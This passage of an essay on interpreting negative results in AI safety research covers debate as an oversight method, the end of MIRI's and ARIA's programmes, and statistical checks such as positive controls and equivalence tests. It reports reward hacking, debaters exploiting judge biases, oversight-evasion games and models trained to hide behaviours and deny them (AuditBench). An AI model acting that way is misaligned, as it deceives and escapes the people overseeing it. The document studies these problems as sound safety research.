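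*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) has since given a simpler protocol for the same class of problems. Bob either shows that Alice's argument is too sensitive to small errors, in which case she loses, or picks a subclaim at random, with probabilities chosen to expose lies. If Alice is lying, he has at least a 1/ρ chance of picking another lie at each level. With ρ = 4 and five levels of subclaims, his chance of picking a lie every time is at least 1 in 4⁵, or 1,024, so running the debate a few thousand times will almost certainly catch her. If each claim has 99 subclaims, checking all of them would take more than nine billion checks. The guarantee now holds for each question, not just on average, and honesty is each debater's best strategy whatever the other does. Li and colleagues expect this to make training much more stable.

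They also proved that no protocol can do fundamentally better if it treats human judgment as a black box that it can consult but has no other information about. All earlier theoretical work on debate had made that assumption. This negative result is even more precise than Barnes and Christiano's because it identifies the assumption that researchers have to drop to go further.

### A growing gap between debaters and judge

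The theorems assume a reliable judge and debaters who have learned to play well. Most experiments have not trained the debaters, and *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (2024) acknowledges this about its own tests. To supervise systems much more capable than people, debate also has to keep working as the judge falls further behind the debaters.

Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, measured this with Elo ratings, the system used in chess, where a 400-point lead means odds of ten to one. They had language models of different strengths play four games between an overseer and a system trying to escape oversight. They then estimated how often oversight would succeed across a gap of 400 points in general ability, allowing for intermediate steps in which each model oversees a slightly stronger one. The estimated success rate was highest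 for debate, at 51.7%, compared with 13.5% for the party game Mafia, 10.0% for spotting sabotaged code and 9.4% for a simulated escape. The rates fell further for stronger systems.

Debate's lead may be partly due to its easier odds, since a judge who guesses between two answers will be right half the time. More encouragingly, stronger judges did better on three of the four sets of questions, while stronger debaters were no better at misleading them. But 51.7% is still far too low for a safety system.

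The best evidence for debate comes from *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind study that did train the debaters. The researchers trained a Gemini model on maths problems, with a weaker Gemini model as the judge. Without a critic, the model learned to exploit the judge's mistakes, and its rewards kept rising while its answers got worse, a failure known as reward hacking. When the model was trained to play both author and critic, the judge remained about as reliable as before. Accuracy peaked at 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without a critic and 77.3% when the researchers rewarded correct answers directly. The gain over training without a critic is small, but accuracy also stayed near its peak, which matters when there is no answer key for deciding when to stop training.

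Kenton and colleagues then made the judge weaker. The model learned to exploit it faster, but an extra round of debate made up for this. They call their results a positive update on debate, with an important qualification. In early runs the critic learned to write very long critiques and won almost every time, because the judge was biased towards them. They had to limit critiques to 150 words, and think that a debater will probably learn to exploit the judge by default. The judge could also solve 66.7% of the problems by itself, only eight percentage points fewer than the trained model.

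Other work with AI judges suggests that some gap is necessary. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) tested five pairs of models on code and logic puzzles. Adding a critic improved the judge's score by 7 to 16 points in three pairs. It made no difference in the other two, where the critic was no better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones. The judges in those two pairs also tended to summarise what the critic said instead of checking it. The cause is hard to establish because there were only five pairs and the ones that benefited were also the most capable.

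Results with human judges are weaker than in 2023. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) had Claude Opus 4.5 debate little-known scientific topics in front of members of the public, about half of whom began with a false belief about the topic. Accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% with debate, whereas a single adviser made no significant difference. Carro and colleagues see this as support for debate with human judges. The direction of the effect seems to support that reading, but people who chose between two answers after the debate were still wrong more than 40% of the time. Among AI judges, debate improved GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9% to 90.4%, but Claude Sonnet 4's appeared to fall from 85.3% to 78.9%.

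Debaters might also learn to exploit people's biases. Irving has warned that systematic human bias could undermine the scheme before training begins. Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, tested this on 369 people, who read debates about detective stories. In some debates one side used jargon, padding, fallacies or a misleading first impression. These tricks moved verdicts 8.6 percentage points towards the side that used them, whether or not it was right. The experiment probably overstates the problem. The researchers kept only manipulations that had already swayed at least one AI judge, and they left the opponent's speeches unchanged, although in a real debate the opponent could have pointed out the trick.

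### Refuted, repaired or undecided

None of these researchers thinks debate as a whole has been refuted. Barnes and Christiano gave up the claim that debate can verify an argument of any length. That claim has not been re-established, and the newer protocols are not designed to re-establish it. The two studies by Parrish and colleagues remain evidence against prepared arguments as an aid to reading comprehension.

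Brown-Cohen and colleagues come closest to claiming a repair, saying that they "mitigate" the problem of obfuscated arguments. Kenton and colleagues are also optimistic. But the optimists are not independent of one another. Irving helped write both the original proposal and the repair, and Brown-Cohen worked on both new protocols and on the training experiment.

Others treat the matter as open. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, which sets out a research agenda for the UK AI Security Institute, calls debate promising but says it still needs, among other things, good human input and a solution to obfuscated arguments. Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, say that debate's viability depends on whether it is easier to persuade people of truths than of falsehoods, as Irving and colleagues hoped in 2018.

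"Undecided" seems the right verdict, mainly because nobody knows how often important questions have stable arguments. Barnes thought it was easy to come up with questions that don't, but allowed that they might be rare, or that her debaters in 2020 had missed more robust arguments. Irving said that experiments since then had been too underpowered to detect the problem, and Barnes agreed. In the same discussion of Brown-Cohen and Irving's post, Pfau suggested starting to measure it by asking whether a textbook uses one theorem to prove another, and letting the debaters but not the judge see the proof. If stable arguments turn out to be rare, the new protocols will still be safe, but they will reject most of the true answers that people wanted debate to find.

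## MIRI and ARIA: research stopped without a refutation

Organisations sometimes end safety research without experimental evidence against it. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American nonprofit, gave up on its main research project in 2020 because progress was too slow. The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British public funder, cancelled an £18 million award in 2025 before choosing a recipient, because it expected ordinary AI progress to produce much of what it had planned to fund. Neither decision is strong evidence about whether the ideas would have worked.

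### What MIRI was trying to build

MIRI (2025) describes its main work from 2000 to about 2022 as technical research on how to build smarter-than-human AI without catastrophe. For several years this was largely mathematics, such as work on how to describe a reasoner that is part of the world it reasons about. MIRI's *2017 Updates and Strategy* (2017) reports that senior staff then concluded that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with roughly human breadth, was probably closer than they had thought. That year MIRI took on new projects that relied much more on programming.

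Most of what outsiders know about these projects comes from one long post, *2018 Update*, by Nate Soares (2018), then MIRI's executive director. Soares named three themes, the most ambitious of which was to find an alternative to gradient descent, the method developers use to train today's models. Gradient descent adjusts a model's numbers in small steps that reduce its errors. The resulting model may work very well, but nobody has designed its inner workings, so it is hard to know what it is optimizing for. MIRI wanted a method that was as widely applicable but transparent from the start, even if slower or harder to use.

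The second theme was to find parts of thinking that a program could carry out transparently, without returning to the hand-written rules of early AI. The third was to run experiments on deeper alignment problems than anyone had yet tested on a computer. The team wrote much of its code in Haskell, a programming language popular with mathematicians, and often reasoned about it using type theory, a branch of logic that can rule out classes of errors before a program runs.

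Soares's aim was "deconfusion", meaning the ability to think about a subject without constantly talking nonsense. His example was infinity, which baffled even the best mathematicians of 1700 but a student can now learn to handle. He hoped for similar clarity about words like "optimisation". He did not expect any of this to produce useful software soon, and warned that the evidence of progress would mostly be abstract arguments, with only weak support from demonstrations.

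That makes it difficult to write a milestone. Soares said MIRI had ideas about which short-term feats would indicate progress, but he did not list them or name a result that would end the work. He did mention one question that could have served as a milestone, which was whether there is a loophole-free way to cap the optimisation inside an optimiser.

### Why MIRI kept the work private

In the same post, MIRI announced that most of its research would be "nondisclosed-by-default". Results would stay inside the organisation unless someone explicitly decided to release them.

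The main worry was that insights into alignment might also help people build more powerful AI. Soares illustrated this with two examples from mathematics. Interval arithmetic replaces each number in a calculation with a lower and an upper bound to show how large the error could be. This makes calculations more trustworthy but no faster, so a discovery like it would be safe to publish. Probability theory, by contrast, was central to how researchers learned to build image classifiers, even though you can run one without thinking much about probability. Soares could not tell in advance whether MIRI's discoveries would be more like interval arithmetic or probability theory, and thought it might take years to find out.

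He also thought that openness was making the research worse. Many MIRI researchers shied away from new ideas because an idea might turn out to be risky before they had thought through its consequences. They reported thinking more freely at closed retreats, where everyone knew that nothing would be shared outside. These are only the researchers' own impressions, but the effect is plausible and would matter a lot to a project that depended on new ideas.

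Finally, he doubted that outsiders were missing much. He compared MIRI's early work to the notebooks of the physicist Michael Faraday, which most scientists could safely ignore until James Clerk Maxwell condensed them into a few equations. People who had read MIRI's papers often misunderstood what the research was for, and explaining it left less time for research.

Soares acknowledged that secrecy would have substantial drawbacks. MIRI would find it harder to recruit researchers and get scientific feedback, and donors would find it harder to judge whether the work deserved support. MIRI seems to have raised enough money anyway. In 2020 it received $4.38 million from the foundation Open Philanthropy and about $2 million from others, and decided it did not need a winter fundraiser.

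### How the project ended

In November 2018 Soares wrote that nobody on the team expected the research to die soon. In December 2019 MIRI reported "steady progress", though it was disappointed with the concrete results. In its *December 2020 Newsletter* (2020), MIRI announced that it had made less concrete progress than it expected and was scaling the work back.

MIRI's *2020 Updates and Strategy* (2020) quotes Soares as saying that the project he was most excited about had "largely failed". He meant that neither he nor Eliezer Yudkowsky, MIRI's co-founder, had enough hope in it to keep it their main focus. He was unsure whether MIRI had carried out the work badly, the problem was inherently too hard, or the underlying theory was flawed. The first would be an execution failure, the second would be an inconclusive result, and the third might be a refutation.

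A rough calculation shows how much depends on the difficulty of the problem. Suppose you began by giving the approach a 50% chance of being sound. You also thought that a sound approach had a 20% chance of producing clear results in three years, and an unsound one had no chance. After three years without clear results, the probability that the approach is sound is

(0.5 × 0.8) ÷ (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 1) ≈ 0.44

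so you should hardly change your mind. If a sound approach had a 90% chance of producing results in that time, the same disappointment would cut the probability to about 9%. The numbers are invented, but the lower figure for success seems closer to MIRI's case, since Soares himself had called the work "blue sky" research.

MIRI stopped the research because it was moving too slowly, which could be true even if the theory was right. Soares argued that alignment researchers need to finish before AGI arrives, so they should drop a slow project in favour of one that might finish in time. Many at MIRI, including Soares, still had some hope for the theory. Some staff tried to rescue the project, while others moved to different experiments or left.

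### What outsiders can learn from it

Other researchers can learn that a well-funded group spent about three years on this approach and that two of its leaders lost hope, which might discourage casual attempts at the same thing. But the announcement did not describe what the team had built, which ideas it had tried or where it had got stuck. A researcher who wants an alternative to gradient descent would have to start from the three themes in Soares's post, and might repeat mistakes that MIRI made in 2018. Barnes and Christiano's post on obfuscated arguments, published the same year as the announcement, was far more useful to later researchers.

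Even the cost of the project is unclear. It was MIRI's largest focus for several years, and MIRI expected to spend slightly more than $7.4 million in total in 2020, but it was running many other research programmes at the same time. Some of these produced public work, including Cartesian frames, a way of describing agents that have no fixed boundary with their surroundings, and infra-Bayesianism, a theory of reasoning when the truth may not be among the possibilities under consideration. Other researchers can still use or criticise that work.

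MIRI could have revealed more about its progress without revealing its ideas. It had published yearly forecasts of its progress in different research areas, including *2018 research plans and predictions* (2018). For the private projects, donors had to interpret phrases such as "steady progress". A similar forecast for those projects, scored each year, would have shown donors how far the work was falling behind.

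Secrecy may also have made it harder for MIRI to work out why the project failed. If the implementation was at fault, an outside expert might have spotted it, but Soares had predicted that MIRI would get less of this kind of feedback.

The case for secrecy is much weaker now that the project has ended. Researchers no longer need privacy to think about it. The worry about helping others build powerful AI has probably weakened too, by Soares's own reasoning. He had written that this worry matters less if AGI is near, because a new theory would then have little time to influence how people build it. Publication could still be a bad idea if the team found something dangerous, which outsiders cannot rule out, and writing up an abandoned project takes time that MIRI might prefer to spend elsewhere. But MIRI could share some of what it learned without publishing everything. Soares had considered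 sharing some findings only with trusted groups, and a funder could ask for a confidential account of what went wrong, much as the National Academies proposed for ARPA-E.

### MIRI's turn to policy

After a period of exploring other options, MIRI changed course in 2023. MIRI (2024) explained that it thought the alignment field was very unlikely to make progress fast enough to prevent human extinction. Meanwhile, the release of ChatGPT had made policymakers more willing to discuss the danger. MIRI's first objective became an international agreement to halt progress towards smarter-than-human AI. Its second was communication, and its third was a continuing portfolio of research. MIRI's *April 2024 Newsletter* (2024) called public communication and policy change the "new top priority".

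By the end of 2025, MIRI had a communications team and a governance team, and supported only a small amount of technical alignment research in-house. Soares and Yudkowsky had published a bestselling book about the danger of AI, and in 2026 MIRI was producing policy memos and an AI news channel.

The pessimism behind MIRI's change of course was a forecast of how much the whole field could do in the time left. It did not come from a new test of the technical ideas MIRI had shelved in 2020, so the change was not a verdict on those ideas, though it could easily be mistaken for one. One commenter on the 2024 announcement predicted that the change would achieve little politically but would dissuade people from technical work.

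### ARIA's plan for a gatekeeper

ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme has a budget of £59 million and is due to end in late 2027. Dalrymple (2024) set out the original plan in *Safeguarded AI* as the programme's director. He began with a weakness in the usual way of testing AI models, in which developers ask a model many questions and count the unsafe answers. This can reveal a danger but gives little assurance that there are no others, because users will ask things the testers did not.

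Dalrymple wanted a guarantee that covers every situation in some very large set I:

for every situation C in I, P(unsafe outcome, given C) ≤ p

where p is the highest risk that people are prepared to accept. He proposed to get such guarantees from a "gatekeeper", a workflow that lets an AI system operate only after a computer has checked a proof of its safety. For an AI that balances supply and demand on an electricity grid, it would go roughly like this:

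1. Engineers, with AI assistance, write a mathematical model of the grid and a definition of harm. They might require that the chance of the AI harming someone who would otherwise have been unharmed is below 1 in 10,000.
2. They train an AI controller to run the grid.
3. Another AI searches for a proof that the controller stays within the limit in every situation that the model allows.
4. A simple program checks the proof, and the operator uses the controller only if the proof passes.

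Checking a proof is much easier than finding one, so nobody has to trust the AI that found it. A mistake in the model of the grid could still make the guarantee worthless, so Dalrymple wanted teams of humans to audit the model.

He divided the programme into three technical areas, each meant to challenge a specific sceptical claim. The first would build tools for writing models and checking proofs, to challenge the claim that nobody can formally specify what it means for a system to be safe in the real world. The second would do the machine learning, to challenge the claim that provably safe AI could not compete economically. The third would develop applications, to challenge the claim that nobody would use provably safe AI.

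This is an unusually good starting point for a programme that might have to report a negative result. For the machine learning area, Dalrymple asked for a controller that had proven safety limits and beat uncertified controllers on both performance and resilience when tested in simulation on an important and complex system. If a capable team had tried for two years and fallen well short, sceptics would have had some real evidence.

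### An £18 million award with no recipient

In April 2025 ARIA published a call for proposals for the machine learning area. *Safeguarded AI* (2025) offered £18 million to a single British nonprofit for work until the end of 2027. The team would develop AI that could help experts write models, reason reliably about them, verify that an action was safe, and train controllers that had a safer backup. ARIA worried that others could misuse these capabilities, so it wanted excellent security and governance as well as good research.

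ARIA planned to spend £1 million first, on up to five teams that would each take three and a half months to prepare a full proposal. Anyone could then apply for the main award if other funders had promised at least £3.6 million, conditional on ARIA paying its share.

Applicants also had to propose a metric for each technical objective, measure how well off-the-shelf tools already performed, and predict how the scores would change over two years, allowing for general improvements in AI. ARIA therefore recognised that progress elsewhere might account for much of a team's apparent success.

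ARIA never made the award. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), an interview published on 28 November, Dalrymple said that each leading AI model of the past year had been more capable than he expected. Measurements by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, had also exceeded his expectations. He now expected many of the capabilities the team was supposed to develop to arrive soon "by default".

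Dalrymple mentioned to two colleagues that ARIA would more likely than not select nobody. One of them, ARIA's chief technology officer, asked whether they could stop the selection immediately. Dalrymple had not realised this was possible. He quickly agreed, and so did the chief executive.

He said this conversation took place close to the application deadline, which the April call had set for 1 October. Unless ARIA postponed the deadline, it made the decision about two months before publishing the interview.

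Stopping at that point was probably better than making the award and cancelling it a year later, after the new organisation had hired staff. If Dalrymple was right about AI progress, the winning team would have spent much of its £18 million on capabilities that ordinary commercial models would soon have offered. But stopping still hurt the applicants, who had presumably put months of work into their proposals and into finding other funders.

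There are two reasons for caution about his forecast. The METR data he cited concerned software research and development, which is quite different from modelling an electricity grid. He also expected many of the capabilities to arrive by default, but not all of them. General-purpose models could become very good at writing mathematical models and finding proofs without anyone showing that a provably safe controller can outperform an ordinary one. The machine learning area existed to make that comparison.

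### Where the money went

ARIA moved the £18 million into the tools for writing models and checking proofs. This was more than the £14.2 million offered in an earlier call for the tools' underlying software and user interfaces, according to Innovate UK Business Connect's *Safeguarded AI* (2025).

*Safeguarded AI*, Nora Ammann's revised programme thesis from May 2026, explains how ARIA intends to use the tools. Ammann had helped run the programme from the beginning and took over from Dalrymple, who became an adviser. She wants large numbers of AI agents to write software along with proofs that it is correct, and she wants people to be able to review what has been proved. The plan keeps some of the cancelled area's concerns. For instance, the tools should support neural certificates, mathematical objects that an AI learns to produce and a simple program can check.

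Ammann gives two reasons for revising the thesis. The first is faster AI progress, which led ARIA to move the money. The second is that timely international consensus on gatekeepers had become less likely, so the programme would concentrate on making society more resilient, starting with cybersecurity.

Consensus had been central to Dalrymple's most ambitious hopes. He imagined the main developers of AI agreeing to use their most powerful systems only with quantitative safety guarantees until the world had adequate defences against rogue AI. In his simplified game-theoretic model, such an agreement could hold if building those defences took less than 15 years and the restricted systems delivered more than 5% of the value of unrestricted AI in the meantime. Ammann's judgement is about politics, and she does not say that either figure was wrong. A gatekeeper could also work without an international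 agreement. Dalrymple's interview about the cancellation did not mention international agreement.

ARIA also dropped the planned second phase of the applications area, which would have covered physical systems such as electricity grids. ARIA explains on its *Safeguarded AI* programme page that it had wanted to demonstrate a safer way of deploying AI than giving people a general-purpose chatbot, but that rapid progress was "falsifying the hypothesis" that dangerous AI might be kept from open release. That hypothesis was about which AI systems would become openly available, and nobody had tested a gatekeeper and found that it failed. Teams already working on applications could finish their projects, and ARIA has since put £22 million into eight new ones that test whether AI can help prove that widely used software and hardware are secure.

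### Conditions for stopping

The main text of the 2024 thesis describes what success would look like in each area but names no result or event that would end work in that area. The figures of 15 years and 5% come closest, since Dalrymple's hope of an agreement depended on them, but he did not say when or how ARIA would check them. His open questions did include the difficulty of attracting strong enough participants for the machine learning area.

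ARIA warned in the April 2025 call that it might fund nobody if it had confidence in none of the teams. That condition concerned the quality of the applicants, but the problem that arose was that ARIA no longer needed the work. ARIA also promised technical milestones in the call, but planned to agree them with the winner. Like ARPA-E's go/no-go milestones, they could not have stopped a project that had not begun.

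ARIA therefore relied on its director's judgement, which let it act quickly, and it may be hard to write a criterion that anticipates this kind of outside change. But ARIA never said how capable ordinary models would have to be before a dedicated team was unnecessary, so outsiders cannot check whether AI had reached that point. Similarly, Ammann lists questions in her thesis that ARIA will keep revisiting, such as whether to assume that leading models will remain reasonably steerable through 2030, but she does not say which answers would change the programme.

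### Abandonment and obsolescence

MIRI abandoned its project without a decisive test because its leaders thought the work was moving too slowly for the time they had left. ARIA's machine learning area is better described as obsolete, because the funder came to believe it would get the results without paying for them. Neither ending gives a funder a reason to reject the underlying idea, but the reasons to try again would differ. Someone could reasonably revive MIRI's approach if they found out what had gone wrong or thought there was more time than MIRI did. ARIA would have reason to revive its machine learning area if ordinary AI models failed to provide the capabilities Dalrymple expected.

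MIRI reported, more or less, that about three years of work had produced less than it hoped, that its leaders no longer thought the approach was the best use of their time, and that they did not know why it had failed. Soares was candid about the uncertainty. The work had not shown that there is no transparent alternative to gradient descent.

In 2025, ARIA's programme director no longer thought a dedicated machine learning team was worth £18 million. ARIA cancelled the award that would have funded research into whether provably safe AI can compete with ordinary AI, so it could report the director's change of mind but no answer to that question.

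ARIA could still get a finding from part of the cancellation by checking Dalrymple's forecast. In its April 2025 call, ARIA set out four technical objectives and asked for a way to measure each. It could choose a metric for each objective, test the best general-purpose models at the end of 2027, when the award would have run out, and publish the results.

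## How to tell an informative negative result from a badly run project

MIRI's leaders could not say why their main project had failed. A programme manager will often be in the same position, with less information. The best first question is how likely the negative result would have been if the approach worked. The less likely the result would have been, the more it counts against the approach.

### How much a failed test should change your mind

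Suppose a manager gives a new deception detector a 20% chance of working. The team's test has a false positive rate of 5%, so a useless detector passes one time in twenty. The test's statistical power is the probability that a detector that does work will pass. If the power is 90%, a working detector fails 10% of the time and a useless one 95% of the time. After a failure, the probability that the detector works is

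(0.2 × 0.1) ÷ (0.2 × 0.1 + 0.8 × 0.95) ≈ 2.6%

If the power is only 30%, a working detector fails the test 70% of the time, so a failure lowers the probability that the detector works only to 15.6%. The team would report a failed test in both cases, but the manager learns very little from the low-power one.

Managers rarely know the power of a test. One who gives even odds to 90% and 30% should expect a working detector to fail 40% of the time, so the probability falls to 9.5%. (This is slightly above the average of 2.6% and 15.6%, because a failure is itself weak evidence that the test was the poor one.)

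The manager can check the test by having the team run it on an older detector that everyone knows works. Suppose a test with 90% power would pass this detector nine times in ten, and a test with 30% power would pass it three times in ten. If the older detector passes, the probability that the new detector works falls from 9.5% to 6.2%. If five such detectors all pass, it falls to 2.6%, about the same as if the manager had known from the start that the test was good. If the team tries only one and it fails, the probability rises from 9.5% to 14.1%.

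### Did a positive control succeed?

The older detector in this example is a positive control, a case where researchers know the effect exists and can check that their experiment finds it. Drug researchers have long relied on such controls. The FDA's *E 10 Choice of Control Group and Related Issues in Clinical Trials* (2001), which sets out international guidance, uses the term "assay sensitivity" for a trial's ability to distinguish an effective treatment from a less effective or ineffective one. If a drug does no better than a placebo, either the drug is ineffective or the trial lacked assay sensitivity. The second possibility is common in conditions such as depression, anxiety and angina, where trials often fail to distinguish even established drugs from a placebo.

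One remedy is a trial in which some patients get the new drug, some a placebo and some an established drug. If the established drug beats the placebo and the new drug does not, the new drug probably doesn't work. If neither beats the placebo, we learn little about the new drug.

The guidance also points out that in a trial meant to show that a drug works, most mistakes make success less likely, so the sponsor has good reason to avoid them. But in a trial meant to show that two treatments are equally good, mistakes such as letting patients skip doses can help the sponsor by hiding a real difference. A team that gets credit for a refutation is in a similar position, because careless work brings it closer to its milestone. A positive control helps because careless work would probably make the control fail too.

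A control can also show that a test measures less than its name suggests. In *CleanScore*, Opoku and Banahene (2026) audited five AI models for contamination, meaning exposure to a benchmark's questions during training. The audit compares a model's score on the published questions with its score on reworded versions, and it found no sign of contamination. As a control, they then trained four other models on the published wording of 100 questions. Accuracy rose by 25 percentage points on that wording, but also by 19 points on rewordings the models had never seen. The audit detects only the difference, about 6 points. They estimate that it missed 76% of the effect (with an interval from 50% to 113%). The clean result for the five models is therefore evidence that they had not memorised the exact wording, but much weaker evidence that they had not seen the questions.

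The control has to be about as hard to detect as the effect the team was looking for. *Measurement Under Selection* (2026) reports that a method for finding patterns in language models' errors recovered several large planted patterns, but warns that this does not show the method can reliably detect a single moderate one. So a manager should ask for the control's result, obtained with the same code and procedure as the main result, and for a reason to think the control was not much easier to detect.

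### Was the baseline strong?

A weak baseline is easy to beat, so losing to one is strong evidence against a new method. Losing to a strong baseline shows only that the method doesn't improve on what people already have, though that may be all the funder wanted to know.

The comparison can still be unfair to the new method. A team may tune a familiar baseline well and the new method badly, much as a trial can make a drug look ineffective by using too low a dose. The baseline may also be so close to perfect that no method could beat it by much, which was the main weakness of DeepMind's test of sparse autoencoders (SAEs). The manager should ask how much room the baseline left for improvement and how many settings the team tried for each method.

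A successful baseline can also serve as a partial positive control. If a simple probe detects harmful intent from a model's activations, the information was present in them. But the probe's success does not show that the team ran the new method properly.

### Was the effect that mattered large enough to detect?

Many researchers report "no effect" when they have only failed to find a statistically significant one. In *Equivalence Tests*, Lakens (2017) found the words "no effect" in 108 articles from a psychology journal. Almost all based that conclusion on a non-significant result, which a small study will often produce even when the effect is real.

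No study can show that an effect is exactly zero, but a study can rule out effects big enough to matter. To do this, researchers choose a smallest effect of interest, Δ, before they see the data. They then run an equivalence test, which consists of two ordinary one-sided tests:

(difference + Δ) ÷ standard error > 1.65

(difference − Δ) ÷ standard error < −1.65

The standard error measures how much the observed difference would vary by chance. The threshold is 1.65, or slightly higher in small samples. If both conditions hold, the researchers can reject any effect of Δ or larger in either direction.

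*Equivalence Testing and Interval Hypotheses*, a textbook chapter, gives an example in which researchers want to show that carrying heavy boxes does not change people's mood. They decide that a difference of less than half a point on their scale is too small to matter, and they observe a difference of −0.32. They then test whether the true difference is above −0.5 and whether it is below 0.5. With 15 people in each group, the standard error is 0.39 and the test statistics are 0.46 and −2.08. The first is too low to rule out a difference of −0.5 or below, so the study is inconclusive. With 200 people in each group and the same averages, the standard error is 0.11 and the test statistics are 1.67 and −7.59. Both tests pass, so the researchers can conclude that any effect on mood is too small to matter. The larger study also shows that the effect is not zero. A negative result can therefore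 be conclusive even when a method has a real effect, if that effect is too small to be useful.

A funder usually cares only whether a new method is better by some minimum amount, so it needs to test only whether the improvement falls short of that amount. Suppose a new lie detector has to catch at least ten percentage points more lies than the old one for the improvement to matter. A team tries the two detectors on 50 lies each, and both catch half. The new detector could still be up to about 16 points better, so the result is inconclusive. With 500 lies each and the same catch rates, the limit would be about 5 points, and the team could rule out a ten-point improvement.

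Ruling out small effects takes large samples. By Lakens's calculations, a test with 80% power needs 70 people in each group to reject differences of half a standard deviation, but 1,713 to reject differences of a tenth. He suggests that researchers with no other basis for choosing Δ use the smallest effect they have the resources to detect. That may be sensible for a psychologist, but a funder should not accept it. A team with a tiny sample would choose a huge Δ, reject it, and claim a refutation, even though nobody had hoped for an effect that large.

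The manager should therefore ask for Δ, the reason for it, and the range of effects that the data leave open. Isager's *TST Tutorial* recommends a related procedure that simultaneously tests whether an effect is below, within or above the range too small to matter. This suits a funder well because it distinguishes between useful, useless and harmful methods.

### Were reasonable rescues tried?

A failure is weak evidence against a method if the team didn't try an obvious fix that could have saved it. DeepMind's negative result became more convincing when retraining its SAEs on chat data closed only about half the gap. The manager can ask a supporter of the method, preferably from outside the team, which two or three changes they would make first, and then check whether the team made them.

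A team that tries enough variations of a failing method will eventually get one to pass by luck. If ten independent variations are all useless and each has a 5% chance of passing, there is about a 40% chance that at least one will pass. So the manager needs a list of every variation tried, including the failures, and should insist that any variation that passes must pass again on new data. *Measurement Under Selection* shuffled a model's errors at random 50,000 times, so that any pattern found in them had to be false. Checking each pattern against data that had been set aside reduced the number of false reports.

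### Did an independent team agree?

Another team can catch mistakes that the original team has stopped noticing. Navaie's proposed code for safety research would require at least one independent replication of any major safety claim, done by people trying to break it. The value of a replication depends mostly on how little the teams share, because two groups that use the same mislabeled dataset may agree and both be wrong.

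AI models now make some checks much less work. In *Instrument Effects in Language-Model Honesty Evaluation* (2026), separate instances of an AI model reviewed the lead analyst's work. Before the main experiment began, one disproved the analyst's claim that a control condition was clean. Another reproduced every headline number with its own code but found that part of the original analysis had missed relevant cases. Because the reviewers belonged to the same model family as the analyst and could miss the same errors, the researchers also had a different company's model repeat two of the main analyses. A check like this can find errors in code and arithmetic, but it can't replace new data.

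### Is the failure explained?

A manager can use a good explanation to judge how far the failure extends. For example, the proof about contrast-consistent search (CCS) showed that a larger model would not fix the method. An explanation is more credible if it also predicts something new. The manager can ask the team to name and try a change that should make the method work if the explanation is right. If the team blames a bug, it should fix the bug and rerun the test.

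### The earlier cases compared

This table applies the six questions to five of the earlier cases. "Prepared debate" is the two-turn study from 2022. ARIA's machine learning area is missing because nobody began the work.

| | GE's magnets | SAE probes | CCS | Prepared debate | MIRI's project |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive control? | No; the reactor was late | Partly; a simple probe succeeded on the same data | Yes; CCS worked without the distracting words | Only later; interactive debate helped on the same dataset | Unknown |
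| Strong baseline? | Not relevant | Yes, but it left almost no room for improvement | Yes; a probe trained with labels | Yes; the story with useful passages marked | Unknown |
| Large enough effect? | Not measured | Probably; one study used 113 datasets | Yes; accuracy fell to chance | Unclear; 16 judges | Unknown |
| Rescues tried? | Yes, but none was affordable | Yes; better training data helped somewhat | Yes; a later repair helped somewhat | Yes; this study was itself an attempt to fix the first | Yes, in private |
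| Independent agreement? | No | Partly; the studies shared authors | Yes on the main experiment, no on another | No; a related team found a benefit under other rules | No |
| Explained? | Yes; equipment and cost | No; several explanations remain | Yes; by a proof | Not firmly | No |
| Best description | Execution failure | Refutation of a narrow claim | Refutation | Evidence against prepared arguments, inconclusive about debate | Inconclusive |

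Counting the favourable answers is a poor way to rank the projects. GE's failure has a better explanation than that of the SAE probes, but the cause was that the equipment was late and the work cost too much, rather than a fault in the idea.

The SAE result does well on most questions but lacks an explanation. That gap matters a lot to someone deciding whether to fund better SAEs, but hardly at all to someone choosing a detector of harmful intent for next year.

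The near-perfect baseline is less of a problem for the SAE result than it seems, because the SAE probes did worse than the baseline on unfamiliar prompts. The limited room for improvement over the baseline cannot explain that.

The refutation of CCS rested on the proof and the experiment with added words, which the independent team reproduced. The same team failed to reproduce another experiment, and that would have been a reason to reconsider the refutation if it had depended on that experiment.

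The debate studies are the hardest to classify. The later interactive study used different rules, so it does not contradict the earlier result, but it shows that the earlier study did not test debate in general. The earlier result might look like a refutation because the baseline was strong and the researchers had already responded to one failure. A manager in 2022 could have noticed this limit by asking whether the judges, who could read the story, resembled the supervisors that debate is supposed to help.

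### When a search finds nothing

Safety researchers often look for something they hope not to find, such as a hidden goal in a model that a company is about to release. A negative result is then good news, and the people involved may not want to question it. Drug researchers face the same problem when they want to show that a drug does not cause a particular side effect. Under the FDA guidance, they should ordinarily include another drug that does cause it, to show that the trial would have detected the side effect.

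The equivalent for AI is to train a model, called a model organism, to misbehave in a particular way and see whether investigators can find out how. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) made 56 model organisms from Llama 3.3 70B. Each had one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as a subtle preference for Russia's geopolitical interests, and was trained not to confess it. An AI investigator questioned each model and made ten guesses about its behaviour, succeeding if any guess was right.

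The investigator succeeded in 35.5% of attempts with only ordinary conversation, and in 58.0% with the best tool, which had a second model write many varied texts for the target to continue. Success also depended on how the researchers had planted the behaviour. Averaged across tools, the success rate was 51.3% for the easiest group of models and 22.2% for the hardest.

These rates can be used to estimate how much an empty search lowers the probability of a hidden behaviour. Suppose a manager thinks there is a 20% chance that a model has a hidden behaviour of this kind, and that the search never raises a false alarm. If a search that catches 58% of such behaviours finds nothing, the probability falls to 9.5%, compared with 16.3% for a search that catches 22.2%.

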